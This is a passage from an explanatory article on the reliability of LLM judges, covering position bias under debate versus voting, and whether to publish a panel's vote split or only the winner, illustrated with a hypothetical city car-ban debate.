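| Chief judge selects a verdict | 82.5% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Chief judge writes a verdict | 82.6% | 74.6% | 74.7% | 84.0% |

Verdicts became less stable after the first round of debate and mostly did not recover. The reviewing panels did about as well as single judges overall, and larger panels did better when the order changed.

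The drop that Ma and colleagues describe as amplified bias may partly be ordinary variation. They encouraged the critic to disagree, and a longer exchange has more chances to turn out differently on a rerun. Their measure doesn't subtract how often the verdict would change if the prompt stayed the same. The reasoning test is also a doubtful measure of bias, because a judge that reasons first may correct a mistake.

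After three rounds of debate with a critic that was insensitive to order, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict in 83.1% of order swaps, compared with 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself. But the critic also ran on a different model from GPT-4o-mini, which may explain some of the improvement.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found a similar contrast between voting and debate. On hard comparisons, a panel of three strong models that voted independently changed its verdict 24.5% of the time when the order of the answers changed, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Debate raised this rate from 38.6% to 65.1% for one small Qwen model. It seemed to lower the rate for a larger Qwen model from 64.9% to 51.8%, but in the paper's main results that model's rate without debate is only 41.3%.

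Discussion also doesn't reliably remove a shared opinion. According to *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority stance after a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Discussion can even strengthen a leaning. Keshmirian and colleagues found that it made groups more willing to accept direct harm.

### Reporting the split or the winner

Suppose nine model judges vote on the car ban debate and the ban's advocate wins 5–4. If the city announces only the winner, residents can't tell this result from a 9–0 vote. Reporting the split would show them that one changed vote would have reversed the result.

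The split doesn't mean that 56% of residents would favour the advocate, or that the ban has a 56% chance of being right. Nine votes are too few to estimate precisely how residents would split. Even if the judges were independent and each favoured the advocate 60% of the time, matching an audience that split 60–40, the opponent would win the panel's vote in 27% of debates.

Model judges may also split differently from human judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes exam answers that one human examiner marked very low and two marked much higher. Of the 26 models that marked the same answers, 22 agreed with the two higher examiners and only one came close to the low marks. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while human raters agreed on 44%.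 Much of that gap came from ties, since direct contradictions were rare among both.

Kohli compared the nine judges' votes with the distribution of human answers, using a distance from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.19 on the items where people agreed most and 0.35 on those that divided them most. Some distance is unavoidable with nine votes, since nine people picked at random would be about 0.18 away from the full distribution on average if three answers were equally popular. Still, the panel's split was least accurate on the most divisive items, where a reader would most want to know how people divide.

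A split is more informative when the judges also report what they thought of each speech. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities. In one example, 19 judges split 8–11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about which quality mattered more.

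Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. This figure counts only comparisons where each judge's answer stayed the same when the order was reversed. The judges agreed much less often on some important qualities, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

For the car ban, the city could publish each model's vote in both orders, along with its assessments of each side's evidence, relevance and replies. If all nine judges rated the opponent higher on evidence and the advocate higher on replies, the 5–4 vote would mostly reflect how they weighed those qualities. Residents could then apply their own weights, which they couldn't do if the city announced only a winner.
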